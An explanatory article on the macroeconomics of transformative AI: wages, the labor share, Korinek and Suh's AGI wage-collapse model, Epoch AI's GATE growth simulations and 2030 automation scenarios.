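# Economists of transformative AI on wage collapse and full automation of labor by 2050

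## What standard macroeconomics expects automation to do to wages

The economics of transformative AI is a young branch of macroeconomics that studies an economy in which machines can do most or all of the work that people now do for pay. Its main questions concern output, wages, employment and the labor share, the fraction of national income that goes to workers (about 60 percent in the United States today). Its models build on those that labor economists developed to study industrial robots and office computers, but its forecasts differ widely.

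Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, is at the low end of forecasts of AI's effect on growth. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2025) estimated that AI would raise US total factor productivity, the output that the economy gets from given amounts of labor and capital, by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years. This would raise GDP by less than 2 percent over the decade. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) contrast that figure with forecasts of "explosive growth", in which world output grows by more than 30 percent a year and so doubles in under three years.

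Acemoglu multiplies the share of tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on each, so his answer depends on the accuracy of those two inputs. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* points out that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put other inputs into the same formula and reached a very different conclusion. Moll and Imas (2026) take a position in between in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* They accept that an explosion in AI's capabilities is already happening, but think growth above 10 percent is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and regard 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline. Current data do not settle the matter. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) used mostly evidence up to June 2026 and found only small effects on US productivity and a small, somewhat mixed effect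 on the labor market.

Three groups have done most to work out the extreme cases. Anton Korinek is a professor at the University of Virginia who also heads research on transformative AI at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, as Cole (2026) reported in *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*. He and Donghyun Suh, an economist from the same university, modeled the transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task humans can. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, found that wages collapse once AI reaches AGI. Epoch AI is a nonprofit research institute that studies what drives AI progress and how it may affect the economy, and its GATE model produced some of the highest growth figures. Mechanize is a startup that builds simulated workplaces where AI agents can learn to do jobs. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025),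 in *Announcing Mechanize, Inc*, said it aims to automate the whole economy. All three founders came from Epoch, which Tamay Besiroglu had co-founded in 2022, according to Dyos (2025), in *A tech founder is getting skewered online*. Epoch's growth forecasts and Mechanize's optimism therefore come partly from the same people.

Public arguments about AI and work often conflate four claims: that labor's share of income falls, that wages fall, that employment falls, and that people become poorer. None of these implies the next. Standard theory is most relevant to the distinction between the first two, and it explains fairly clearly why wages can rise while labor's share falls.

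### Tasks, machines and workers

Most economists in this debate use a task model, which treats output as a combination of many tasks, such as reviewing a contract or wiring a house. Machines can do some of the tasks, workers can do all of them, and a firm gives each task to whichever does it more cheaply. Suppose a lawyer costs $60 an hour and reviews three contracts an hour, so each review costs $20. If software does the same review for $5, the firm switches to software. The lawyer could win the work back only by accepting less than $15 an hour.

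How much this matters for the rest of the economy depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one task replaces another. When it is below 1, tasks are gross complements, and the scarce ones limit output. For example, a firm with unlimited contract reviews still needs somebody to negotiate the contracts. Korinek and Suh assume an elasticity below 1. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) set it at 0.5 in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, but note that published estimates fall on both sides of 1.

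Automation pushes wages both down and up. The displacement effect pushes them down, because machines take over tasks and the workers who did them compete for the human work that is left. The productivity effect pushes them up by lowering prices. When contract reviews become cheaper, for example, so do legal services, and clients spend the savings on other things that people help to produce. Where tasks are complements, having more of the automated ones also makes each hour of the remaining human work more valuable.

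The second effect can be small. If the software charged $19 per review instead of $5, it would still displace the lawyer but save the client only $1. Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call this "so-so" automation, and it is the kind of ordinary automation that workers have most reason to fear. Manning, by contrast, argues in *The Labour Market Impact of New Technology* that past predictions of mass unemployment failed because they counted only the workers who lost out first, a visible and concentrated group. Those who gained were mostly in old occupations across the economy, where nobody connected their jobs with a new machine.

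Technology has also repeatedly created new tasks for people, which restore some of the demand for labor that automation removes. Acemoglu and Restrepo make this effect central to their explanation of why people still have work after two centuries of mechanization.

### Share and size

The arithmetic that connects the labor share to pay is short. In any economy, the average wage equals output per worker multiplied by the labor share:

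wage = labor share × output per worker.

In an economy that produces $100,000 per worker and pays 60 percent of it to labor, the average wage is $60,000. If automation cuts the labor share to 45 percent but raises output per worker by half, to $150,000, the average wage rises 12.5 percent, to $67,500, even though labor's share has fallen by a quarter.

If the labor share falls from 60 to 45 percent, output per worker must rise by one third to keep labor income per worker unchanged. In the most extreme of Korinek and colleagues' scenarios for 2030, the labor share falls by that much and GDP is 32 percent higher than it would be without AI, so total labor income hardly changes. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, uses this result to illustrate how little can be inferred about workers' earnings from the labor share alone.

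The identity always holds, so it cannot be used to predict anything. It also describes average pay, which can rise while many people's pay falls. Predicting whether output per worker will grow fast enough to offset a shrinking labor share requires a theory of who gets the gains.

### Why the gains usually reach workers

In *Robot Arithmetic*, Caselli and Manning (2017) show that in the simplest version of their model, with one good and one kind of labor, no improvement in technology can lower the wage in the long run, provided that investors supply capital at an unchanged return. This holds whether the new machines help workers or replace them.

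The proof starts from the fact that, under constant returns to scale (twice the inputs give twice the output) and perfect competition, payments to labor and capital use up the whole of output. Labor therefore receives what is left after capital has had its due:

wL = F(L, K, θ) − (r + δ)K

Here w is the wage, L labor, K the capital stock, θ the state of technology, r the interest rate and δ the rate at which capital wears out. When θ improves, output F rises. Firms also change how much capital they use, but the last machine they add produces just enough to cover its cost, so this adjustment doesn't reduce wages, and the whole first-order gain goes to labor.

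Suppose an economy produces 100 a year with machines worth 400, whose owners need an annual return of 10 percent to cover interest and wear. The owners receive 40 and the workers 60. An invention then raises the output of the same workers and machines to 110. For a time the owners may receive the entire gain, and wages may even fall. But a return above 10 percent attracts investment, and as machines are added there are fewer workers for each one, so the return falls back to 10 percent. The old machines then earn 40 again, the new ones earn just enough to cover their own interest and wear, and at least 70 is left for workers. If the capital stock has by then grown to 1,000 and output to 175, capital receives 100 and workers 75. The workers' share of output has fallen from 60 to 43 percent, but their pay has risen by a quarter.

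With many goods and many kinds of workers, the conclusion weakens somewhat. Caselli and Manning show that the average real wage rises as long as investment goods do not become more expensive relative to consumer goods, and most data show them becoming cheaper. At least one type of worker must gain in any case. All types gain if people can move freely between occupations, because relative wages then stay constant. Such movement is plausible over a generation, but much less so for workers who are well into a career, such as a fifty-year-old accountant.

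Digitopoly's *An old result on automation and wages* (2019) traces the idea to a 1965 book by Herbert Simon, earlier than the idea's authors first realized. Simon had started by asking what happened to horses when machines replaced them. He thought technology could lower real wages only if it needed so much capital that interest rates rose sharply.

In standard models, all the productivity gains from automation reach wages in the long run. Later work by Ben Moll, Lukasz Rachel and Pascual Restrepo showed that this result can fail if savers supply more capital only at a higher return, because capital's owners then keep part of the gain and wages can fall. Korinek and colleagues use the same capital-supply schedule in their 2026 scenarios. They still accept the long-run result for standard models, and the labor share falls in their scenarios because the capital stock has not had time to adjust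 in the years before 2030. Moll himself doubts that growth will reach double digits, so an economist can be skeptical of very fast growth and still think automation could hurt workers.

Caselli and Manning discuss other exceptions. Technology might increase firms' market power, so that higher mark-ups absorb the gains. Or an input other than labor might be scarce. If robots needed a rare earth, for example, the benefits could go to the mines' owners. The theorem also compares settled states of the economy and does not cover the transition between them, which may last a good part of someone's working life.

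### Estimates from twelve countries

Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, approach the question from a different side. They hold capital per worker fixed and ask which labor share would give the highest wage. Under constant returns, output per worker y depends only on capital per worker k and on the technology in use, which they index by the labor share λ that goes with it. The wage is then λ · y(k, λ), and its response to a higher labor share has two parts:

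∂ ln w / ∂λ = 1/λ + ∂ ln y / ∂λ

The first term is the gain from labor's larger share of output, and it is always positive. The second is the change in output itself, which can be negative in an economy rich in capital because labor-intensive methods leave much of that capital underused. Under a condition on the curvature of output, the wage has a single peak, where the two terms cancel. The position of the peak depends only on k, since k is the only other quantity in the equation. Automation that lowers the labor share raises wages if the share is above its level at the peak and lowers them if it is below.

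Autor and Kausik fitted a standard production function to data from the United States, Japan and ten European countries, and estimated that all twelve are above the peak. The estimated benefit of a lower labor share is smallest in Italy and largest in Denmark. In the United States, a 1 percent fall in the labor share (about 0.6 percentage points) goes with a 2.4 percent rise in the wage. By this estimate, the falling labor share accounted for 16 percent of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019, and productivity growth and capital accumulation explain most of the rest. In the other eleven countries, the labor share rose slightly after 1995, which they estimate reduced wage growth by about 6 percent.

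There is reason to treat the size of these effects with caution, because it can depend on the units used to measure capital. In the simplest case, with an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1 and productivity held constant, the labor share that maximizes wages is 1 divided by the natural logarithm of k, the amount of capital per hour of work. If an economy has $200 of capital per hour of work, wages peak at a labor share of 19 percent. If the same capital is counted in thousands of dollars, k becomes 0.2, its logarithm is negative, and wages rise with the labor share all the way to 100 percent. The choice of units should not change the result, but it does here because holding productivity constant while tasks shift between workers and machines amounts to an assumption about how well a dollar of machinery replaces an hour of labor, which is much of what the dispute over automation is about.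 Autor and Kausik add that where the labor share falls because firms gain market power, they would expect wages to fall too.

### The work that only people can do

All these arguments depend on workers staying scarce. In Caselli and Manning's model, the return on capital falls back because each additional machine has fewer workers to go with it. Machines that could replace workers in every task would need no workers, so investors could keep adding them without running short of labor. Caselli and Manning write that if robots became identical to people, labor would no longer be a fixed factor, and in a steady state wages would fall to zero, along with the prices of all goods. They call this total abundance and leave the path to it for another model. Potlogea and Ho explain explosive growth from the same property, that an economy can accumulate AI labor far faster than it can raise people. Autor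 and Kausik's curve also includes this limit, since a labor share of zero means a wage of zero, however large total output is.

Korinek and Suh respond to the usual reply, that new tasks will appear as they always have, by breaking work into much smaller pieces. Prompt engineering, the job of writing instructions for AI systems, is a new occupation, but it consists of deciding what one wants, drafting a request, reading and judging the result, and perhaps trying again. People did all of that long before AI existed. If new jobs only recombine old elements, a machine that can perform those elements can do the new jobs too.

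This answers the argument from history only if the list of elements is finite. Korinek and Suh defend that possibility by pointing to the finite computing capacity of the human brain, but they also model the opposite case, in which tasks grow more complex without limit and wages may rise forever. Their AGI scenarios drop the assumption that some work will always remain that only people can do. Without that assumption, an employer has no reason to pay a worker more than the machine would cost. For the lawyer with the contracts, that limit was $15 an hour, and it falls whenever the software gets cheaper.

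## How wages collapse in Korinek and Suh's model

In Korinek and Suh's model, the wage can fall to what a machine earns even while some work can still be done only by people. Both the range of tasks that machines can do and the stock of machines grow over time. Wages fall before machines can do every task if the range of tasks grows much faster than the stock of machines. If machines can eventually do every task, wages fall whatever happens to the stock.

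### Tasks ranked by computation

Korinek and Suh rank all tasks by how much computation they require. A frontier marks the most demanding task that a machine can do, and it rises exponentially, as computing power has done for decades. People can do every task, but machines can do only those below the frontier. The share of tasks below the frontier is Φ.

The ranking determines the order in which machines take over tasks, but not what the tasks cost once automated. Below the frontier, one unit of capital does the work of one unit of labor, whether the task is adding a column of figures or drafting a merger agreement. Capital includes computers, robots and factories, and in the basic model firms can move it freely between tasks.

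The effect of a rising frontier depends on how the tasks are distributed. If there is a hardest task that people can do, the frontier eventually passes it and Φ reaches 1. For the case with no upper limit, Korinek and Suh use a Pareto distribution, which has a long tail of ever harder tasks. Machines then take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year but never take over all of them. At 10 percent a year, roughly a third of those tasks are still left to people after ten years and about an eighth after twenty.

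### When labor stops being scarce

Firms spread their capital K evenly over the tasks that machines can do, which gives each task K/Φ. They spread labor L over the rest, which gives each of those L/(1 − Φ). Workers earn more than machines as long as the first amount is larger than the second, or

K/L > Φ/(1 − Φ).

When this condition fails, there are more workers than the human-only tasks can profitably use. Some of them move to tasks that machines can also do, where an extra worker adds as much output as an extra unit of capital. Since all workers in the model are alike, no employer needs to pay anyone more than that, and wages throughout the economy fall to the return on capital. Output is then A(K + L), where A is the economy's productivity, and a unit of either input earns A. The condition does not depend on the elasticity of substitution σ, so even when tasks are strong complements,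 the remaining human-only tasks cannot keep wages up once labor is this plentiful.

Korinek and Suh set A = 0.5, σ = 0.5, K = 4.6, L = 1 and Φ = 0.608, so as to start from a labor share of 66 percent. With these values of σ and L, the formula for output becomes

Y = A / [Φ²/K + (1 − Φ)²],

which gives about 2.14. The wage is the marginal product of labor, Y²(1 − Φ)²/A, or about 1.40. K/L is 4.6 and Φ/(1 − Φ) is only 1.55, so labor starts out well on the scarce side.

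The table shows what happens as machines become able to do more tasks while the capital stock stays at 4.6.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Return on capital | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 100% |
| 58% | 2.00 | 1.42 | 0.13 | 71% |
| 60.8% (start) | 2.14 | 1.40 | 0.16 | 66% |
| 70% | 2.54 | 1.17 | 0.30 | 46% |
| 80% | 2.79 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 22% |
| 82% or more | 2.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 18% |

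At first automation raises wages, because it puts idle capital to use and lets people concentrate on the remaining tasks. As those tasks become fewer, displaced workers crowd into a smaller set, and eventually this lowers wages more than the gain in productivity raises them. The wage peaks when machines can do 58 percent of tasks. The calibrated economy starts slightly past that point, so wages can rise only if the capital stock grows.

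The collapse is complete before full automation, when machines can do 82 percent of tasks. The wage is then 0.5, about 36 percent of its starting level and exactly what it would be in this model with no automation. Output is 31 percent higher than at the start. Capital income has risen by 1.57 and labor income has fallen by 0.90, so the owners of capital could compensate workers in full and still come out ahead, though nothing in the model makes them do so.

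Wages can fall much more abruptly, as in another of Korinek and Suh's examples, which has ten units of capital per worker and a σ of only 0.2. Wages climb faster and faster until machines can do about 80 percent of tasks, then drop by about 85 percent before machines can do 91 percent, so rising pay in such an economy would not mean that workers were safe.

### The race between automation and investment

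In practice the capital stock would not stay fixed. Automation raises the return on capital, so households save more, and the new machines make labor scarce again. How much this helps wages depends on how much households save.

Wages do best in the case covered by Caselli and Manning's theorem, where investors supply any amount of capital at an unchanged return. In Korinek and Suh's calibration that return is 14 percent, of which 10 percent covers depreciation and 4 percent makes households willing to wait for their money. Wages would then keep rising as long as any human-only task remained. When machines could do 90 percent of tasks, the wage would be 13.7, nearly ten times its starting level, but the economy would need 19 times its starting capital. Saving can therefore prevent wages from collapsing before full automation, but once machines could do the last task, the wage would immediately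 drop to 0.5, however much capital there was.

If the supply of harder tasks never runs out, the outcome depends on which of two growth rates is higher. One is the growth rate of capital. With full use of machines, capital earns a return (A) of 50 percent. Subtracting 10 percent for wear (δ) and 4 percent for households' impatience (ρ) leaves 36 percent. Dividing by 2 for their preference for steady consumption (η) gives long-run capital growth, (A − ρ − δ)/η, of 18 percent a year.

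If machines take over more than 18 percent of the remaining tasks each year, capital cannot grow fast enough, and the wage falls to 0.5 and stays there. Between 9 and 18 percent, wages grow forever, but faster automation makes them grow more slowly. Below 9 percent, capital is plentiful, slow automation limits wage growth, and wages grow at twice the rate of automation. Wages grow fastest, by 18 percent a year, when the automation rate is exactly 9 percent. At that rate of automation, people lose half of their remaining tasks in about eight years.

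These thresholds depend on a very high saving rate, so they should not be taken as limits on how fast a real economy can automate before wages collapse. Households in the calibrated model save 56 percent of output in the long run, while at the start 22 percent is enough to replace worn-out capital. If they saved only 25 percent, capital would grow by 2.5 percent a year, and any faster rate of automation would eventually make wages collapse.

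The paper contains an apparent error about the middle range. In the March 2024 text, which the Centre for the Governance of AI hosts as *AGI Scenarios*, Korinek and Suh write that the labor share there converges to one, but their formulas imply that it converges to zero. At an automation rate of 12 percent, wages grow by 12 percent a year and output by 18 percent, so labor's share halves about every twelve years. The slip probably comes from the appendix, where a labor share of one belongs to a case that the proof has just ruled out. The abstract of the National Bureau of Economic Research edition changes the condition for wages to rise forever from a thick enough tail of hard tasks to slow enough automation, but this change does not address the labor share. The error does not affect the results for wages. With the labor share corrected, wages in the middle range rise without limit while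 labor's share of income falls toward zero.

### Four simulations

Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios from the same starting point. In the business-as-usual scenario, machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year. Output grows by about 2 percent a year, and wages rise almost as fast as capital income, so the labor share falls slightly.

In the baseline AGI scenario, machines can do every task after 20 years. Wages grow slightly at first and then collapse before full automation. Output growth settles at 18 percent a year, while the wage stays at 0.5. That growth rate doubles output about every four years but is still well below the 30 percent that Epoch AI calls explosive.

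In the aggressive scenario, full automation takes five years, and wages collapse after about three. Investment makes little difference over such a short time. The share of tasks that machines can do rises by almost 8 percentage points a year, so it would pass the 82 percent mark after 2.7 years even if the capital stock did not grow.

The last scenario combines a burst of automation with a long tail of tasks that people still do, perhaps for legal or cultural reasons. Wages collapse about as they do in the aggressive scenario, but start to rise around year 9, when the economy has accumulated enough capital to make labor scarce again. Even a temporary collapse could last for a large part of someone's career.

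The dates for AGI are inputs to the model. They come from Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award for work on deep learning. In 2023 he expected AGI in "5 to 20 years but without much confidence", as quoted in Korinek's *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024). The simulations show what would follow if AGI arrived at either end of that range, but they provide no evidence that it will.

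They also require machines to do physical work, which Korinek and Suh's definition of AGI includes. Korinek's policy paper defines AGI by intellectual tasks and separately assumes that capable robots will follow soon afterwards. He expects in that paper that robots that can do any human task will take longer than five years if AGI comes quickly. That makes the aggressive scenario hard to defend as a description of the whole economy. The burst scenario fits better, and Korinek gives the automation of cognitive work as a possible cause of such a burst. But wages recover in that scenario only if the tail of human tasks lasts, and they would fall again if robots later took over the physical work too. Korinek and colleagues use the 2024 scenarios as one of the benchmarks for their most extreme case, which stops in 2030.

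### Scarce minerals and automated research

Two changes to the model push wages in opposite directions. The first, adding a fixed factor such as land or minerals, pushes them down. As capital accumulates, each new machine has less of the fixed factor to work with, so the return on capital falls and households eventually stop adding more. Automation continues, so wages collapse even if there will always be tasks that only people can do. Korinek and Suh test this in an economy where minerals account for 10 percent of income and machines take over a constant fraction of tasks each year. Wages peak after about ten years, and labor stops being scarce after 25.

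The wage also ends up lower than in the baseline AGI scenario, at 0.14 instead of 0.5 with the same impatience and wear, because investors stop building once the return falls to that level. But the labor share settles at a positive level instead of falling to zero, because the capital stock stops growing.

The second change is to let machines do research. So far A has been constant, and with it the wage after a collapse. If automated research raises A, that wage rises too. Korinek and Suh find that growth accelerates without limit once

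Γ > (1 − Φ)(1 − θ),

where Γ is the share of research tasks that machines can do and θ measures how much existing knowledge helps researchers find more. Suppose machines can do 80 percent of production tasks, and new ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates, with θ at −2. Machines then need to do more than 60 percent of research tasks. Beyond that point output becomes infinite in finite time, and so does the wage, because a worker earns at least A whether or not labor is still scarce.

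No real economy can produce infinite output, but the result still shows that a worker whose pay has collapsed to a machine's earnings can get richer if machines become productive enough. The proof uses easier assumptions than the rest of the paper. Korinek and Suh raise the elasticity of substitution to 1, which weakens the bottlenecks from tasks that machines cannot do, and they assume that capital never wears out. They expect fixed factors to limit both production and research eventually, but they do not combine the two extensions in one model, so the paper does not show whether wages would recover before minerals or energy ran short.

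In the basic model, more capital never hurts workers, because firms can use it for any task. Computing power is less flexible, so adding more of it can lower wages in the short run. If a breakthrough suddenly makes many tasks automatable, people keep doing them until there are enough chips. During that time, each new data center lowers wages by displacing more workers. Further investment in computing starts to raise wages again only once nobody does those tasks any more.

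### Jobs reserved for people

A society could also decide not to automate everything it can. Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for jobs that people may keep for humans even after machines can do them equally well, such as priest, judge and lawmaker. If society keeps enough tasks for humans, labor stays scarce, just as it would if machines couldn't do those tasks.

They then ask how a government that cared only about wage growth would use this power. It would let machines take over 9 percent of the remaining tasks each year, the rate at which wages grow fastest. In the 20-year scenario, the government would not intervene until year 14, because automation would not exceed that rate before then. It would then slow automation, and wages would grow exponentially instead of collapsing. At first this would reduce output only slightly, but eventually the economy would lose almost 100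 percent of what it could have produced with full automation.

That figure compares two growing economies. Output still rises very fast under the slower policy, so people don't become poorer than they are today. But a government would have to keep turning down a growing gain, part of which could compensate workers directly. Korinek favors compensation because a small part of the additional output could leave everybody better off, though he acknowledges the political obstacles.

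He also doubts that reserved jobs would last. Some protections are temporary, such as the time it takes to build robots or the current legal requirement that a judge be human. Even where the law requires a doctor, the doctor may become a "human veneer" who passes on an AI's diagnosis. Korinek expects other kinds of demand to last longer. Parents may want a human to look after their children, and football fans may want to watch human players. But as machines improve, people will have to give up more quality to get a human provider, and fewer may be willing to. Korinek and Suh add that it may become hard to justify leaving verdicts to error-prone judges when machines are demonstrably fairer, and that people may become unable to tell a robot priest from a human one.

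### Unequal skills, and no unemployment

All workers in the basic model are the same, so they all stop being scarce at the same time. In another extension, Korinek and Suh limit how complex a task each worker can do. When the automation frontier passes a worker's limit, that worker's pay falls to what a machine earns, while workers with higher limits may continue to get raises. If task complexity has no upper bound, the incomes of a shrinking group at the top can rise forever while nearly everyone else's pay falls to that level. People who have built up the most skill have the most to lose when the frontier passes their limit. The average wage could therefore rise for years after most workers' pay had collapsed.

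In the model, the wage adjusts until firms want to hire everyone, so even at full automation all workers have jobs, at a wage of 0.5. Korinek accepts the common argument that comparative advantage will always give people something to trade with machines, however capable the machines are, but he points out that this implies nothing about the terms of trade. Horses still have a comparative advantage in something, but the combustion engine destroyed most of their economic value.

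Full employment at 36 percent of the old wage is not very plausible. Minimum wages would rule out many such jobs, and some people would rather live on savings or benefits than take them. Others could not cover their rent on that pay. Much of the model's wage cut would therefore become unemployment. The model also has a single representative household that owns all the capital and receives all the wages, so its total income rises even as its wages collapse. A real household with no capital would have only the wage of 0.5.

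## Simulations of growth, jobs and labor's share before full automation

Korinek and Suh assume a pace of automation, while Epoch AI's GATE model (Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues, *GATE*, March 2025) calculates it from global investment in AI, which in turn depends on how much work AI already does. The 2026 scenarios by Korinek, Charles Jones and colleagues lack this feedback loop, but they include wages, the labor share and unemployment, which GATE omits.

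### Labor that an economy can build

The argument behind GATE comes from Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), who reviewed the case for and against very fast growth in *Explosive growth from AI automation*. Output depends on labor, capital and ideas. A richer economy can build more machines and pay for more research, but it can't add workers in the same way. AI that could do all human work would remove this limit. According to Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a summary of the review, all three inputs could then grow in step with the economy. Doubling all three more than doubles output, because everyone can use the same idea at once. Each round of reinvestment would therefore bring a larger proportional gain, and growth would accelerate. The summary acknowledges that institutions, or bottlenecks nobody has noticed yet, might prevent this.

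The Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, objects in *The limits to explosive growth* that such results are very sensitive to one parameter. Suppose output is proportional to X^α, where X stands for all the inputs that investment can increase. If α is even slightly below 1, returns diminish and growth eventually slows, but if it is above 1, output accelerates toward infinity.

This is a good objection to forecasts of endless acceleration but a weaker one to forecasts of a few decades of very fast growth. With α at 0.9, a hundredfold increase in inputs still raises output 63-fold. GATE does not need α above 1 either, since it holds general technology constant and includes research only on chips and AI software. By default, though, it gives land and natural resources no weight in production, which puts α at 1 after full automation. Users can raise that weight to 0.3, and the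 same hundredfold increase then raises output only 25-fold.

### From chips to digital workers

GATE simulates a planner who divides each year's world output among consumption, ordinary capital, computing hardware, and research on hardware and software. Spending on AI increases effective compute, or computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Unlike a better chip design, which helps only chips built afterwards, a better algorithm makes every existing chip more useful.

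Some of this compute trains AI models, which determines the tasks they can do. Past a threshold, each tenfold increase in training compute automates the same additional share of tasks, until AI can do them all. The rest of the compute runs "digital workers". Their number in any task is the compute assigned to it divided by the compute needed to do one person's work, and harder tasks need far more. Human and digital workers together produce a total labor input T, which combines with capital K:

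Y = A · T^0.65 · K^0.35

The additional output pays for more compute, and the cycle repeats.

Potlogea and Ho report that growth in the default simulation can exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated 30 percent of tasks. Explosive growth, above 30 percent a year, requires automating about 50 to 70 percent of tasks.

### Why Baumol effects slow growth but don't stop it

The usual reason to doubt such figures is the Baumol effect, in which tasks whose productivity lags take up a growing share of spending and slow overall growth. For example, if software makes legal research almost free, court hearings become a larger part of the cost of a lawsuit. GATE includes this effect through a substitution parameter ρ of −0.65, or an elasticity of substitution of about 0.6.

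A simple illustration, which is not one of Epoch's simulations, shows how strong the effect is. Suppose all tasks have equal weight and AI becomes unlimited in a share f of them. Total labor input is then multiplied by

- (1 − f)^(1/ρ) if displaced workers cannot move to other tasks, and
- (1 − f)^(1/ρ − 1) if they can.

With f at 30 percent, unlimited AI multiplies labor input by only about 1.7 if displaced workers stay idle and 2.5 if they move to the remaining tasks. At 50 percent the multiples are 2.9 and 5.8, and at 90 percent they are about 35 and 345. The Baumol effect therefore limits what AI can add at any level of automation, but the limit rises steeply as more tasks are automated. Even with a substitution parameter of −5, the strongest complementarity that GATE allows, unlimited AI in 30 percent of tasks would multiply labor input by 1.5, mostly because displaced workers add to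 the output of the remaining tasks.

These are one-time gains, so the growth rate depends on how long they take to arrive. With the capital stock unchanged, multiplying labor input by 2.5 raises output by 80 percent. That is about 12 percent a year if spread over five years, or 3 percent a year over twenty. GATE's growth of over 20 percent at 30 percent automation therefore depends partly on how quickly the simulated planner reaches that level of automation and how much capital the economy builds on the way, so it is not a general rule about partly automated economies.

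The value of −0.65 is uncertain. Erdil and colleagues took it from published estimates of how easily capital replaces labor in the whole economy, which is not the same as how easily one task replaces another.

Epoch also built three optional frictions into GATE. In the first, developers undervalue the benefits of research by a factor of ten. In the second, investors see a 50 percent chance that automation will stall at 30 percent of tasks. The third prevents displaced workers from ever moving to another task. With all three on, Potlogea and Ho still find growth of 12 percent a year at 40 percent automation, about the peak rate of the fastest-growing East Asian economies in the twentieth century, and explosive growth around full automation.

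### What GATE gets wrong

In GATE's default simulation, the world economy grows by 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves consider extremely unlikely. In their podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin put the chance at about one in a thousand. Benzell pointed out that average output in every sector would have to rise at that pace, including the output of people who mine ore by hand or clean houses in India.

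The simulated planner also invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, nearly a quarter of world output. By comparison, the Stargate data center project, one of the largest commitments at the time, was for $500 billion. The planner spends so much because workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and full automation would let AI produce much of that value. Undervaluing research barely changes the first year's investment. Adding investor uncertainty lowers it to about 15 percent of world output, still far more than anyone spent. In its launch announcement for *GATE*, Epoch AI (2025) links such unrealistic results to the assumption that AI can replace people in every task without robots or other equipment.

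The investment error casts doubt on the growth results, because the model's compute, and therefore its speed of automation, depends on that investment. Epoch AI's documentation describes the results as conditional on the model's assumptions, not as Epoch's own forecasts, and calls the numbers much less reliable than the general dynamics.

GATE's outputs include consumption, investment and the share of tasks automated, but not wages or the labor share. Erdil and colleagues write that the current version cannot model wages, prices or interest rates. GATE also does not predict unemployment, since users choose whether displaced workers find new tasks immediately or never.

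Its production function still allows a rough inference about pay. If AI were unlimited in 30 percent of tasks, those tasks would cost nothing, and in a competitive market the people doing the rest would earn all of the 65 percent of income that goes to labor input. Their wages and total output would both rise by 80 percent. In practice, AI needs chips, and the chips' owners would take part of that income. After full automation, wages would fall to the cost of a digital worker. But very fast growth before full automation is not evidence that wages are falling.

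### Reviews and Epoch's position

Ben Golub, an economist at Northwestern University, wrote a largely favorable review that Epoch AI published. His one real disagreement was with the idea of accumulating labor. He thinks algorithms and specialized hardware accumulate, while a digital worker is a program that somebody switches on and off. Erdil and colleagues call labor accumulation a metaphor and expect other ways of modeling AI to give similar predictions. They are probably right, since the equations only require chips and algorithms to accumulate.

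Golub's other criticisms matter more for the results. GATE keeps ρ constant, although AI that does routine work for experts today may replace those experts later. It also leaves out new tasks, such as taking part in trials of drugs that AI has developed. The GATE paper acknowledges both omissions and leaves them for later versions of the model. Golub adds that companies may do too much AI research because they do not bear the risks it creates. Epoch designed GATE's research friction mainly to represent too little research, though users can also set it to represent too much.

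Benzell objects to using the same elasticity of substitution for every pair of tasks, which assumes that trimming a hedge replaces driving a bus as well as any other task would. Fradkin concedes that macroeconomists do this all the time, and Korinek and colleagues do it too. Fradkin gives the podcast's transcript as an example of a task whose automation saves little labor. Software now produces the transcript almost unaided, but without the software there would probably be no transcript.

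Potlogea and Ho reply that GATE has critics on both sides. Skeptics want the model to include slower adoption and a role for robotics, while some AI researchers want it to include AI that rapidly improves its own software. They also note that GATE leaves out progress in other technologies, which would make growth faster. From this they argue for optimism with moderate confidence. They think the chance that growth over 30 percent a year will be possible by the end of the century is neither below 1 percent nor above 99 percent. GATE reasonably supports this modest conclusion. But errors in opposite directions need not cancel out, and the error already visible, in investment, makes GATE's growth too fast.

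### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues published their scenarios in September 2026 through Anthropic's institute. They write in their own names, but they take one input, the share of tasks AI already affects, from records of how people use Claude at work.

The authors divide workers into the 62 percent in cognitive occupations (such as management, sales and office work) and the rest. AI directly affects only the cognitive group. Workers who lose cognitive jobs have to search for new ones, mostly in the other group, where they are at a disadvantage. The authors attach no probabilities to the scenarios.

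| At the start of 2030 | Without AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labor share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Average wage, compared with no AI | – | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Cognitive wages, compared with no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages, compared with no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
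| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The substantial scenario shows how the calculation works. AI can help with 30 percent of the economy's tasks, people use it for 40 percent of the work in those tasks, and it raises productivity there by 0.45 in logarithms, or about 57 percent. Labor accounts for 60 percent of costs. The gain in total factor productivity is therefore

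0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032,

or about 3 percent. GDP rises by more than that because higher returns also attract capital, and the capital stock ends up 14 percent larger than it would be without AI.

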